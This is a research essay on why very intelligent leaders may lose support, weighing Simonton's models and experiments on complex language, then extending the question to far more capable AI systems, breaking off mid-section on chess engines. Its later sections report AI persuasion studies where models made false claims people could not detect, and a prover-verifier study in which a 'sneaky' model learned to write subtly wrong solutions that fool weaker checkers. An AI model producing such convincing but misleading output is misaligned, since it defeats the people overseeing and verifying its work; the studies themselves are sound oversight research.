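The difference is probably not just between experts and ordinary people. In 2000, CNN collected ratings of past presidents from 58 experts and 1,145 viewers. Simonton's *Personal and Situational Factors Predicting Greatness Ratings of US Presidents* summarises a later analysis, which found that Brilliance and five other predictors had very similar weights for both groups. So the public also seems to think well of brilliant past presidents. People may have judged the results for themselves or learned at school whom to admire.

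Winning by a wide margin is also a poor guide to later greatness. *Simple method for predicting American presidential greatness from victory margin* tested a formula combining victory margin with Arthur Schlesinger's proposed cycles of American politics. The formula predicts above-average greatness for presidents who won by wide margins in periods devoted to public purposes and for those who won narrowly in periods of private interest. If the formula is right, a trait could reduce a president's majority without reducing his eventual reputation.

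Much of an election result does not depend on either candidate's intelligence. Simonton notes that Harding ran in circumstances that favoured his party whoever the nominee was. A fair test of whether voters dislike brilliance would also have to include losing candidates, since data on presidents leave out anyone who lost for seeming too clever.

### Reputation and biography

The most serious objection to the straight-line result is that biographers already knew how each presidency had turned out. If they describe successful presidents as wise and curious and failed ones as dull, Brilliance will correlate with greatness even if intellect made no difference. Removing the president's name does not solve this, because the biographer's opinion of him can still show. One extract in Simonton's slides concludes that its subject "loved justice and lived out in thought and act the eternal right".

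The best reply rests on the books presidents published before their election, since their later reputation cannot change that record. In his first study of greatness, in 1981, Simonton found that presidents who had published such books later received higher ratings, and the same record also correlates with Brilliance. But it is only a rough sign of intellect, and historians, who write books for a living, may favor presidents who also wrote them.

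Partisanship is a smaller worry. Brilliance is unrelated to a president's party, which suggests that the biographical sources did not systematically flatter one side.

A related objection is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of every individual quality. Simonton replies that experts' ratings of presidents' character and integrity do not correlate closely with their ratings of greatness. He considers Wilson a great president but not a great person, and Carter the reverse. This rules out a halo that covers every quality, but a narrower one could still raise ratings of intelligence, since people may expect a great president to be clever without expecting him to be honest.

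According to a critique in Skeptic, the experts also judge past presidents by present-day attitudes. Its example is a ranking that places Joe Biden 34th for luck, probably because he lost his first wife and two of his children, although 25 of the 46 presidents lost children. This would matter for intellect if modern scholars value it more than earlier ones did. But Simonton found that Brilliance predicted greatness about equally well for earlier and later presidents and correlated with every earlier survey he checked.

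The survey of biographers ties presidential success less exclusively to intellect than Simonton does. In an essay for History News Network, the psychologists who ran the survey list intellectual breadth and depth among the traits of successful presidents, but rank them behind assertiveness, concern for the less fortunate and striving for achievement. They also suggest that Franklin Roosevelt benefited from being willing to deceive and that Carter's honesty may have harmed him. Simonton found no relation between greatness and achievement drive, so which traits appear linked to success depends partly on whether anonymous raters or biographers score the presidents.

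### What students infer from a few facts

Simonton's best-known equation predicts greatness from Brilliance and five other variables: years in office, years of war, scandals, assassination and having been a war hero. The 1986 version accounts for 82% of the differences in experts' ratings, or 77% without Brilliance. In the 2006 version, years in office have the largest weight (.55), compared with .29 for Brilliance. Assassination also raises a president's rating (.24).

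Simonton ran an experiment in 1986 to find out why such facts matter. Students with no special knowledge read profiles of hypothetical presidents and other leaders and rated them. He reports that the students closely reproduced the experts' greatness ratings (.84) and gave the predictors roughly the same weights. The facts influenced the students' ratings by affecting how strong, active and good the leader seemed.

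The facts may be fair signs of performance, since a president who serves two terms without a scandal has probably done some things well, and students can see this as easily as historians. Or historians may be doing what the students did, forming an impression from a few striking facts and judging greatness by it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If people also expect intelligent leaders to be good ones, as they seem to, some of the correlation between Brilliance and greatness may reflect that expectation rather than anything the president achieved.

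### Rival equations

Stewart McCann proposed alternative formulas for greatness in 1992, using other combinations of personality, circumstances and the spirit of the times. In his reply the same year, Simonton examined more than two dozen personal characteristics and found that only intelligence correlated positively with every available measure of greatness. He maintains that other predictors add nothing once his six are in the equation.

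All such formulas warrant caution, including Simonton's. He chose the five facts in his equation from about 300 possible predictors. About 15 of those would be significant at the .05 level by chance alone, and he had fewer than 40 presidents to test them on. He guarded against this by requiring the equation to work on three different surveys, and he has since repeated it on newer ones. But the surveys all rate nearly the same presidents and agree almost perfectly, so an accidental pattern in one would reappear in the others. The sample grew by only a handful of men between 1986 and 2006.

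## Whether a gap in communication explains the pattern

Gibb's remark that the crowd prefers people it can understand also explains why very intelligent leaders might lose support. Ratings and election results cannot test this explanation, because a voter may understand a brilliant candidate and still dislike him, and nobody asked the managers' raters whether they understood their manager. Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied the difficulty of a message and then asked people what they thought of its author.

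### Hard ideas, hard words and social distance

Antonakis and colleagues attribute three difficulties to very intelligent leaders: hard ideas, hard language and seeming unlike the group. These can occur separately. Suppose a manager wants to move the spare stock from ten shops into one warehouse. The company will then need less spare stock overall, because the shops rarely run short at the same time.

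A leader's staff may understand every word of her explanation and still not see why holding less stock won't cause more shortages, because the idea is too hard for them. They may be able to grasp the idea, but not when she describes it as "pooling uncorrelated demand shocks". Or they may understand and agree with her but feel that she isn't one of them.

A short quiz and a plain-language version of her talk would distinguish these cases. If the plain version improves both the staff's answers and their opinion of her, her language was the problem. If they still can't say what would happen when several shops run short in the same week, the idea itself is too hard. If they answer everything correctly and still rate her below a less intelligent manager with the same plan, something other than poor understanding explains her lower rating.

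Simonton's comprehension limit covers both hard ideas and hard words. Antonakis and colleagues also write that failing to understand a leader makes that leader seem less typical of the group. If so, a plain-language version might improve ratings mainly by making the manager seem more like her staff, and the quiz would be needed to show whether the staff had learned anything from it.

### Needlessly long words

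In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments to test whether this works.

For the first experiment, he took extracts from six personal statements for graduate study in English. He made one version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, where there was one, and another by replacing only every third such word. Each of 71 students read one extract, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence in the decision. Together, the two answers gave a score from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident admission. The average was 0.67 for the original extracts, −0.17 for those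 with every third word replaced, and −2.1 for those with every word replaced.

A thesaurus can also spoil a text by supplying words that don't quite fit, so Oppenheimer tried the reverse. He took the abstract with the highest share of long words from a set of 25 sociology dissertation abstracts and replaced those words with shorter ones by a similar mechanical rule. Readers of the version with shorter words thought its author was more intelligent. He also compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and told half of the readers that Descartes had written it.

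| What made the text harder | Students | Average, easier version | Average, harder version | Two-sided p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in an admissions essay | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
| Complex translation, author named as Descartes | 39 in all | 6.5 | 5.6 | .06 (both Descartes rows together) |
| Complex translation, author not named | – | 4.7 | 4.0 | – |
| Original long words in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
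| Italic, hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |
| Printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | .01 |

The first row uses the admissions score, and the others use ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Oppenheimer reports every effect as significant at the .05 level. Two-sided tests on his published statistics give the weaker results in the last column, so none of the first four experiments is convincing on its own. Together, four results in the predicted direction are much stronger evidence, provided he did not leave out experiments that failed.

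Stanford students, who are presumably well above average in intelligence, preferred the simpler version of the sociology abstract. This also casts some doubt on Simonton's assumption that simple language would look unsophisticated to intelligent people. Experts may react differently, as Oppenheimer acknowledges, since they read jargon easily and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. The students also did not know that anyone had simplified the text, so the experiment did not test whether simplification seems condescending.

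These students could probably work out what the hard versions meant. The penalty was for the extra effort, whereas Simonton's theory assumes a breakdown in understanding. The experiments also covered only written texts that had a simpler version with roughly the same meaning. A leader who uses a long word because no short one is as exact may not face the same penalty.

### Whom people blame for difficulty

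That experiment changed the font but kept the words the same, so the lower ratings came from the effort of reading. Oppenheimer also printed the instructions in the hard-to-read font so that readers wouldn't blame the author for it, but they still rated the author as less intelligent.

Faint, streaky printing had the opposite effect. Students who read the faint copy, where the cause of the difficulty was obvious, rated the author a point higher than those who read a clean one. Oppenheimer suggests that people overcorrect for a source of difficulty they can see. With only 27 students, the size of the reversal is very uncertain. But if he is right, followers should penalise a leader less when they can blame the difficulty on something else, such as a subject known to be complicated.

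Listeners who can't follow a leader may also blame themselves. Ohio State University's *Talking politics in simple language increases engagement* (2017) describes an experiment by Hillary Shulman and Matthew Sweitzer in which students who answered simply worded political questions reported liking politics more and having more confidence in their political abilities. If difficult language convinces listeners that a subject is beyond them, they may defer more to the speaker, which would raise a brilliant leader's influence.

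Reputation mattered more than language in the Descartes experiment. Naming Descartes raised the author's rating by about 1.7 points on average, whereas the easier translation raised it by 0.8. The harder translation with his name scored well above the easier one without it. We therefore expect obscure language to hurt new leaders more than those with a record of being right.

These results also don't fit the usual account of very clever leaders, in which followers find the leader too clever for them. Oppenheimer's readers thought the writer of the difficult text was less clever. If difficult language explains the managers' ratings, colleagues should underestimate the intelligence of the highest scorers. Researchers could check this by asking raters to guess their manager's IQ.

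### Misjudging the audience

A leader who wants to be clear may still not know what the audience is missing. For a 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while others tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the tune in their heads and find it hard to imagine hearing only knocks.

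In 1989, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this kind of error the curse of knowledge. They showed some participants companies' actual earnings and asked them to predict less informed people's forecasts. The participants had money at stake and would have been more accurate if they had ignored the actual earnings, but their predictions leaned towards those figures. Trading in an experimental market reduced the bias by about half.

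Both studies concern knowledge rather than intelligence. The tappers were no cleverer than the listeners and would have done just as badly with the roles reversed. A manager of average intelligence who has spent twenty years in a department may therefore be harder for a newcomer to follow than a brilliant manager who arrived last month. To support Simonton's theory, researchers would have to show that intelligent people misjudge their audience more than less intelligent people with the same knowledge. The opposite seems at least as likely, since working out what someone else doesn't know takes reasoning.

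The curse of knowledge should also weaken with feedback. A manager can ask staff to explain a plan back and try again if they misunderstood it, whereas Newton's tappers could not find out what their listeners were hearing. A large gap should therefore do more damage in a speech than in a working relationship with plenty of questions, which is what the managers in the field test had.

### Presidents who change how they speak

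Political psychologists measure the complexity of ideas separately from the difficulty of words. Integrative complexity is a score, usually from 1 to 7, for how many sides of an issue a statement recognises and how well it connects them. Statements that all use short words can get different scores. "This tax is wrong" would score 1. "This tax would help schools but hurt small shops" recognises two considerations and would score about 3. Adding that the rate should depend on a shop's size connects the two considerations and would raise the score to about 5.

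The psychologist Philip Tetlock used this measure in 1981 to compare what presidents said before and after they were elected. According to Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK. For Now*, every president he studied except Herbert Hoover spoke with more complexity after the election. Taking office presumably did not make them more intelligent. They might have learned more about the issues, but presidents running for re-election spoke simply again, which suggests that they adapted to the audience.

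Presidents can evidently speak more simply than they do in office, and they do so when they need votes. This counts against the assumption that leaders' speech directly reflects their intelligence. Speechwriters account for some of the change, and the strain of a campaign might also reduce complexity unintentionally. But if a leader's IQ fixed the difficulty of the message, the complexity of the same person's speech would not rise and fall with the electoral calendar.

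Tetlock's comparison does not show that simplifying helps a candidate win. If both candidates in a race simplify, simplicity cannot explain why one of them won. For example, *Are American Presidents Becoming Less Rhetorically Complex?* (Conway and Zubrod, 2021) found that both Joe Biden and Donald Trump scored low by historical standards in debates, inaugural addresses and State of the Union speeches. *Does Complex or Simple Rhetoric Win Elections?* (Conway, Gornick and colleagues, 2012) addressed the separate question of whether simpler rhetoric gives a candidate an advantage in US presidential campaigns.

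Simple rhetoric may also do harm after the election. Scientific American describes research in which leaders' statements stayed simple before the First World War but became more complex as the Cuban missile crisis neared its peak. This would fit Gibb's idea that people choose leaders who speak simply and are governed worse as a result. But leaders who have already decided to fight have little reason to discuss the other side's case, so the decision for war may have caused the simple rhetoric rather than the reverse.

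### Plain language and voters

Research on party programmes deals with the wording itself. Bischof and Senninger (2018), in *Simple politics for the people?*, scored 175 Austrian and German manifestos from 1945 to 2013 on a readability index called LIX:

LIX = words per sentence + percentage of words with seven or more letters.

Scores around 40 are normal for German, and those above 55 are very difficult. The manifestos averaged 54.7, so most were hard to read. The simplest was the Austrian People's Party's in 1983 (43.4), and the hardest was the German Free Democrats' in 1980 (63.4). An extract from the Austrian manifesto has 9 words per sentence and 24% long words, which add up to a score of 33. An extract from the German one has 35 words per sentence and 39% long words, for a score of 74.

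To check the LIX index, Bischof and Senninger also scored some familiar texts. Kafka's *The Trial* was rated simpler than Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*, although readers have argued for a century about what Kafka meant. Kafka expressed difficult ideas in easy words, so a low LIX score does not show that people will understand a leader's plan.

Parties that used more populist rhetoric wrote more simply. In the model with controls, the predicted score is roughly five points lower for a manifesto with a great deal of populist rhetoric than for one with none, a difference larger than the standard deviation of 3.9. Without controls, populist rhetoric accounts for only about 3% of the differences between manifestos.

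Bischof and Senninger found that voters knew more about parties with simpler manifestos. Survey respondents placed these parties closer to where experts placed them on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. Few voters read manifestos, so the effect would have to come mostly through journalists and through speeches written in the same style. The finding also concerns knowledge rather than support, and a voter who learns exactly where a party stands may decide to vote against it.

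Experiments give a cleaner test because the researchers decide who sees which wording. In *Can Simple Language Affect Voters' Political Knowledge and Their Beliefs About Politicians?*, Bischof and Senninger (2025) ran large, preregistered survey experiments in Germany. Simpler statements increased respondents' political knowledge. Respondents also used the language to guess a politician's social and economic background, which supports the idea that language affects whether a speaker seems to be one of the people.

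*How informative and persuasive is simple elite communication?* (2019) reports nearly the opposite result for knowledge. In its two experiments, simple rhetoric informed citizens less than complex rhetoric did, regardless of the issue or the speaker's party. Simple rhetoric was persuasive only when a politician addressed people who already agreed. One possible reason for the conflict is that a message can be simplified either by using shorter words and sentences, which makes the same content easier to absorb, or by leaving out arguments, which gives people less to learn.

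Plain language does not reliably win votes either. Kittel, a political scientist, tested simple language along with other features of populist messages and found that it had no effect or a negative effect on vote choice. This unexpected result led her to change the focus of the study. Some respondents may have found the simple statements less competent, or felt talked down to, as Simonton supposed they would.

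In Simonton's models, anyone who understands the leader counts as a supporter, but together the political studies distinguish understanding from support. In the German experiments, simpler language increased people's knowledge, but clearer candidates did not regularly gain votes. If making a candidate easier to understand adds so little support, leaders may also lose less support than in the models when people fail to understand them.

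### Seeming unlike the group

The idea that a cerebral leader seems unlike the group comes from the social psychologist Michael Hogg, whom Antonakis and colleagues cite. Hogg argues that when people think of themselves as members of a group, they prefer leaders who embody what they think the group stands for. A leader like this is typical of the group in the sense of being close to its ideal rather than its average, just as the most typical supporter of a football club is an unusually devoted one.

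In a 1997 laboratory experiment, Sarah Hains, Hogg and Julie Duck told students that a group's leader was either typical or untypical of it. When the researchers emphasised group membership, the typical leader had a clearer advantage. The experiment supports Hogg's account of typical leaders, but the researchers did not vary the leader's intelligence.

How the idea applies to intelligence depends on what the group values. A team of salespeople may think of itself as practical and see a bookish manager as an outsider, while a team of physicists may see its cleverest member as the most typical. Like Simonton's fourth model, Hogg's account allows a brilliant leader to succeed in the right group, but it depends on the group's picture of itself, which need not match its average IQ. Two teams with the same average IQ but different attitudes to cleverness should prefer different leaders, and comparing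 such teams would be a good test of the account.

The word "prototypical" also causes some confusion. The scales in the managers study describe behaviour that people consider typical of good leaders. Intelligence is part of many people's picture of a leader, so a very intelligent manager may seem more like a leader and less like one of the team. The ratings on these scales do not show which impression prevailed, because the questionnaire was not designed to measure how much managers resembled their teams.

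### Stress and giving directions

Fred Fiedler, an American psychologist, offered an explanation that does not depend on the gap. In the cognitive resource theory that he and Joseph Garcia published in 1987, a leader's intelligence helps the group only under three conditions. The leader must tell people what to do, since otherwise the group can't carry out the leader's plans. The group must be willing to cooperate. And the leader must not be under much stress, particularly from a difficult boss, because worry takes up the attention that careful thinking requires. Under stress, leaders do better to rely on experience.

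In their meta-analysis, Judge, Colbert and Ilies found that stress and directiveness affected the relation between intelligence and leadership, as the theory predicts. The theory therefore has better support than the comprehension limit. It also gives another reason for the low average correlation, which would combine leaders in good conditions with leaders whose intelligence helped them little.

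However, Fiedler's theory does not readily explain a peak near an IQ of 120. If stress makes intelligence useless, the relation should be flat among stressed leaders, and if stress makes it harmful, their ratings should fall as intelligence rises across the whole range. A downturn confined to very intelligent managers would require those managers to be under more stress than others, perhaps because their bosses feel threatened by them. This explanation would not require staff to misunderstand their managers, and it would predict that the downturn disappears among managers who get on well with their boss, however much more intelligent they are than their staff.

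### Resentment of superior ability

Followers may also understand a clever leader and resent the cleverness. This explanation almost reverses Simonton's, because followers have to recognise that a leader is more able than they are before they can resent it. A leader who explains a good idea clearly could then increase the resentment by showing everyone how good the idea is.

Eugene Kim and Theresa Glomb reported in 2010 that colleagues more often mistreated employees with higher cognitive ability. The relation was stronger for people with dominant personalities and weaker for warm and cooperative ones. But the study covered employees in general, and subordinates may mind a boss's ability less than colleagues mind that of a rival for the same promotion.

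Because of that difference, comparing ratings from peers and subordinates could test the two explanations. If resentment causes the downturn, it should be steepest in ratings from peers, who compare themselves with the manager most directly. It should be steepest in subordinates' ratings if the cause is poor comprehension, since subordinates are probably further below the manager in intelligence. Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings from both groups but published only combined results.

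Resentment could also put the peak in the same place as poor comprehension does. Take Simonton's first model, in which everyone less intelligent than the leader accepts the leader and nobody has trouble understanding. Now subtract a constant cost, c, for each standard deviation by which the leader exceeds the group's average:

F(z) − cz.

Above the average, the benefit of extra intelligence shrinks while the loss stays the same. The score peaks where the height of the bell curve equals c. If each standard deviation loses the leader the equivalent of 20% of the group, the peak is at an IQ of 119, the same as in Simonton's main model. A loss of 10% moves the peak to 127, and a loss of 30% moves it to 112.

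The disadvantage could equally come from social distance or from the leader's impatience. A peak near 120 is therefore not evidence for a comprehension limit in particular, because any constant disadvantage of the right size would produce the same peak. The two models differ at higher IQs. With a constant disadvantage of 20%, a leader with an IQ above about 139 scores lower than a person of average intelligence, which never happens in Simonton's main model. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need far more leaders in that range than the managers study had.

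### Leaders who lose interest

The leader's own behavior could also cause the decline in ratings. A brilliant manager may find the staff's problems dull, as Hollingworth's pupil J. found the other boys' games, and so stop listening before they have finished and spend less time with them. The staff would understand such a manager well enough and have good reason to give a low rating.

Some results from the managers study count against this explanation. Because Antonakis and colleagues controlled for personality, a general dislike of company or lack of warmth should not explain the curve. If boredom were the cause, we might also expect the curve to bend most on the scale for attending to people's individual needs, but the bend there was only about average. Very intelligent managers were also not clearly more likely to avoid leading.

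However, the personality scores came from the managers' own answers and described what they were like in general. Someone can be warm and patient with friends and still be bored by a particular job. Simonton reports that intelligence is associated with charisma among presidents. But presidents have spent years persuading people to vote for them, and brilliant people who dislike that work rarely become president.

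Boredom is hard to tell apart from poor comprehension because both should lessen when a leader moves to a brighter group. J.'s success in his new class fits either explanation. Researchers could separate them by measuring, for example, how much time a manager spends explaining a plan and how often he interrupts. If very intelligent managers make as much effort as others and their staff still score lower on a quiz about the plan, boredom is not the reason.

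### From complex speech to intelligence

Language can explain the managers' curve only if more intelligent people speak in a more complex way and their colleagues think less of them for it. Oppenheimer's experiments support the second condition, at least for students reading needlessly difficult texts. For the first, he cites James Pennebaker and Laura King, who found that students who used more long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. But he also cites evidence that people use more big words when they feel insecure. Difficult language is therefore an unreliable sign of intelligence, and people may dislike it partly because they dislike those who are trying to impress.

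A rough calculation suggests that the two steps together have a weak effect. In Oppenheimer's first three experiments, complexity correlated between −.21 and −.30 with readers' judgements. If intelligence correlated .3 with the complexity of managers' speech, which is a guess, multiplying that by −.25, near the middle of Oppenheimer's range, would give an effect of about −.08. Each standard deviation of intelligence would then lower a manager's rating by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. On the corrected curve for managers, ratings at an IQ of 130 fall by about .35. To account for that, needlessly long words would have to harm ratings several times more at work than they harmed judgements in the laboratory, or do most of their harm at the very top of the IQ range.

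There is even less evidence about hard ideas. Oppenheimer tried to keep the ideas the same, and the political studies mostly compared ways of presenting a position. They did not test whether followers reject a good solution because they cannot understand it, even after a leader has explained it as plainly as possible. This case matters most for Simonton's theory, because a leader who uses simpler words may still need a complicated plan.

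Weidmann and colleagues' lottery experiment already has much of what a direct test needs, including ability scores for both managers and workers. A new version could give teams a problem that requires a complicated plan, then ask the workers what the plan was and why it should work, and have them rate their manager. Half of the managers could also be trained to explain things plainly. If large ability gaps between managers and workers lowered both the accuracy of the workers' answers and the managers' ratings, and training removed most of the loss, the gap in communication would be a good explanation. If ratings fell while the answers stayed correct, resentment or social distance would be more likely.

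## Whether a far more capable AI can make itself understood

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so an AI system doesn't have one. Researchers can count how many people a system outscores on a set of questions. But if scores follow the normal distribution, only about one of the eight billion people alive has an IQ above 200, so there would be nobody to compare a system with beyond that point. A system might also be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

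Simonton's model therefore can't predict how people would respond to an AI far more capable than themselves. It can still serve as a thought experiment about when such a system would have a legibility penalty, meaning that people accept it less because they can't follow its reasoning.

### Simonton's model at its limit

Simonton built his models for human groups, so what follows is new arithmetic on his formula and not a result he reported. In Model 3, a leader's score is the share of the group that can follow the leader minus the share that is more intelligent:

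2F(z) − F(z − d) − 1.

If the leader's advantage, z, keeps growing while the comprehension limit, d, stays at one standard deviation, F(z) and F(z − d) both approach 1. In the limit, nobody is clever enough to criticise the leader and nobody can understand it, so the score approaches 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

A score of zero is higher than an exactly average person's −.16 and lower than the best human leader's .19. A person with an IQ of about 105 also scores zero.

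The result changes if a more capable mind is also better at explaining. With no critics, the score is the share of people who can follow, 1 − F(z − d). The table shows this share for a mind ten standard deviations above the human average.

| Comprehension limit d (SD) | Lowest IQ that can follow (SD 16) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can | .00 |
| 5 | 180 | .00 |
| 9 | 116 | .16 |
| 10 | 100 | .50 |
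| 11 | 84 | .84 |
| 12 | 68 | .98 |

Explaining itself five times better than Simonton's leaders would barely raise the AI's score. The score falls back to zero unless the comprehension limit widens at least as fast as the AI's lead grows. If it widens faster, the score approaches its maximum of 1. To match the best human leader, though, the AI only has to make itself clear to people with IQs above 114, who are 19% of the population.

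As with human leaders, the score depends heavily on how the model counts people who cannot understand the AI. It would approach −1 if they opposed the AI instead of staying neutral, and .5 if they supported it half as strongly as people who understand it. The model also assumes that only people cleverer than the leader can criticise it, but someone of average ability can notice that a forecast was wrong, and other AI systems could look for errors too.

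The rival formula, F(z) − cz, subtracts a constant penalty for each standard deviation of superiority. With a penalty of .2, which puts its peak in the same place as Model 3's, a mind ten standard deviations above average scores −1, while an average person scores .5. Researchers could hardly tell the two formulas apart among managers, but they give completely different scores for a far superior mind. More data on managers near the peak would not settle which formula to extend.

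### Explaining to one listener at a time

An AI system can talk to each person in a mixed audience separately, so it doesn't have to give everyone the same message. It could give an engineer the equations and a new employee a worked example.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) lists further advantages that AI systems may have over human persuaders. AI systems don't tire, so they can continue a conversation as long as the other person wants, often at lower cost. They can also draft many replies and use the one most likely to work. They have no reputation to protect in the way people do, which weakens one of the reasons Simonton gives for leaders avoiding simple language.

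These advantages would help most with difficulties caused by a leader's impatience or misjudgment of the audience. A listener can ask the same question repeatedly without annoying anyone. But even endless patience helps with a hard idea only if there is some explanation the listener can understand.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested several of these advantages, although they measured persuasion rather than comprehension. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, before and after the model argued for it.

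A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one experiment and 52% more in another. This may be because the model could respond to each person's objections, though a conversation also contains more words. The speechwriter method, in which a second model was trained to predict which of at least 12 drafts would change the participant's mind most, also helped, but less. Using the second model's choices added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models and an average of 0.6 points for commercial ones.

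Information about the participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some had also been trained on details such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The result is evidence against the idea that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring its arguments to each person. It counts less against the idea that AI can tailor its explanations, because even a model without the extra information could respond to what the participant wrote. The experiments did not test whether people understood the issue better when answers were pitched at what they already knew.

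### Do larger models become harder to follow?

In the same experiments, a model built with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. The increase was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, which is the fairer comparison. If capability made AI systems harder to follow, we might expect the largest models to be less persuasive.

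Among models that AI companies had trained with their own methods, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness (0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9). A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. It also beat an older GPT-4o of about the same size by 3.5 points. Differences in training explain that gap and could easily explain its lead over the larger models, so these results don't show that persuasiveness declines in the largest models.

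The study fitted straight trend lines, which cannot rule out a downturn any better than a straight line through managers' ratings can. A more basic limitation is that the models argued about familiar policies with people who could easily follow the arguments. The study is good evidence that more capable models had not yet become less persuasive on ordinary subjects.

### AI against expert persuaders

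By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy, chatted about it for around 14 minutes with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again.

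The human debaters had considerable help. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue about. They received about eight hours' pay for preparation, bonuses for doing well against the AI, and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

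| Persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their results did not improve significantly. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader was convincingly better than the AI.

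In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Speed and length explain most of the AI's lead. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI won because it could say more, not because it put things better than the best human debaters did.

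This counts against the expectation that a cleverer speaker will be harder to follow. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, three times as many as when it was held to human length, and participants rated its arguments as stronger and felt they had learned more. Its lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). We would expect the opposite if participants had been overwhelmed. But knowledge of an issue is different from intelligence, and most adults can follow arguments about UK policy.

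Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A leader needs lasting support, and a single conversation with a stranger is a poor model of a leader's relationship with followers.

### Persuaded but not better informed

A person can change their mind without understanding the reasons they were given. Hackenburg and colleagues had an automated system check the persuaders' claims and found that participants could barely tell true ones from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

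In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the settings that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Another model, told to invent information, made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

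These participants expressed support but could not detect errors, so their opinions are weak evidence that they understood the AI. A better test would be to ask them to explain the argument or find a mistake in it.

### Solutions that people cannot check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a test of this second kind in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call an answer legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They trained a language model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions got longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

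The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People could do this reliably with solutions from before the training, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

To make the solutions legible again, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other:

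1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The verifier trains again, with some of the new solutions added to its examples, and the cycle repeats.

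After several rounds of training, the model solved more problems than it had at the start, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as its original ones. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but with only a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. This looks a little like Simonton's comprehension limit, since a verifier may be too weak to check the solutions at all. However, Kirchner and colleagues say they may simply have chosen the wrong settings for the smallest verifiers.

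Grade-school maths can be explained clearly, but the model became hard to follow because its training didn't reward clarity. In that respect it is more like a manager who doesn't bother to explain than one whose ideas are too advanced. This is encouraging, because developers can reward clarity. The results also come from GPT-4-family models, and Hackenburg and colleagues were already using GPT-5.4 in their 2026 experiments, so the results show what one kind of training did rather than how readable current systems are.

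The sneaky role shows a danger in the same method. As training went on, the solutions written in this role contained subtler mistakes, and people became worse at spotting them in a pilot test that had some design flaws. A system that learns what convinces a weaker reader can use this to inform or mislead them.

### Strong chess engines with weak partners

Chess offers a cleaner test of cooperation across a large gap in ability, because one rating scale covers both people and machines, and machines have been better than the best people for decades. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired a strong partner, Leela, with a weak one, Maia. Leela is an open-source engine based on DeepMind's self-taught system AlphaZero. Maia is a program trained to play like a human amateur at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

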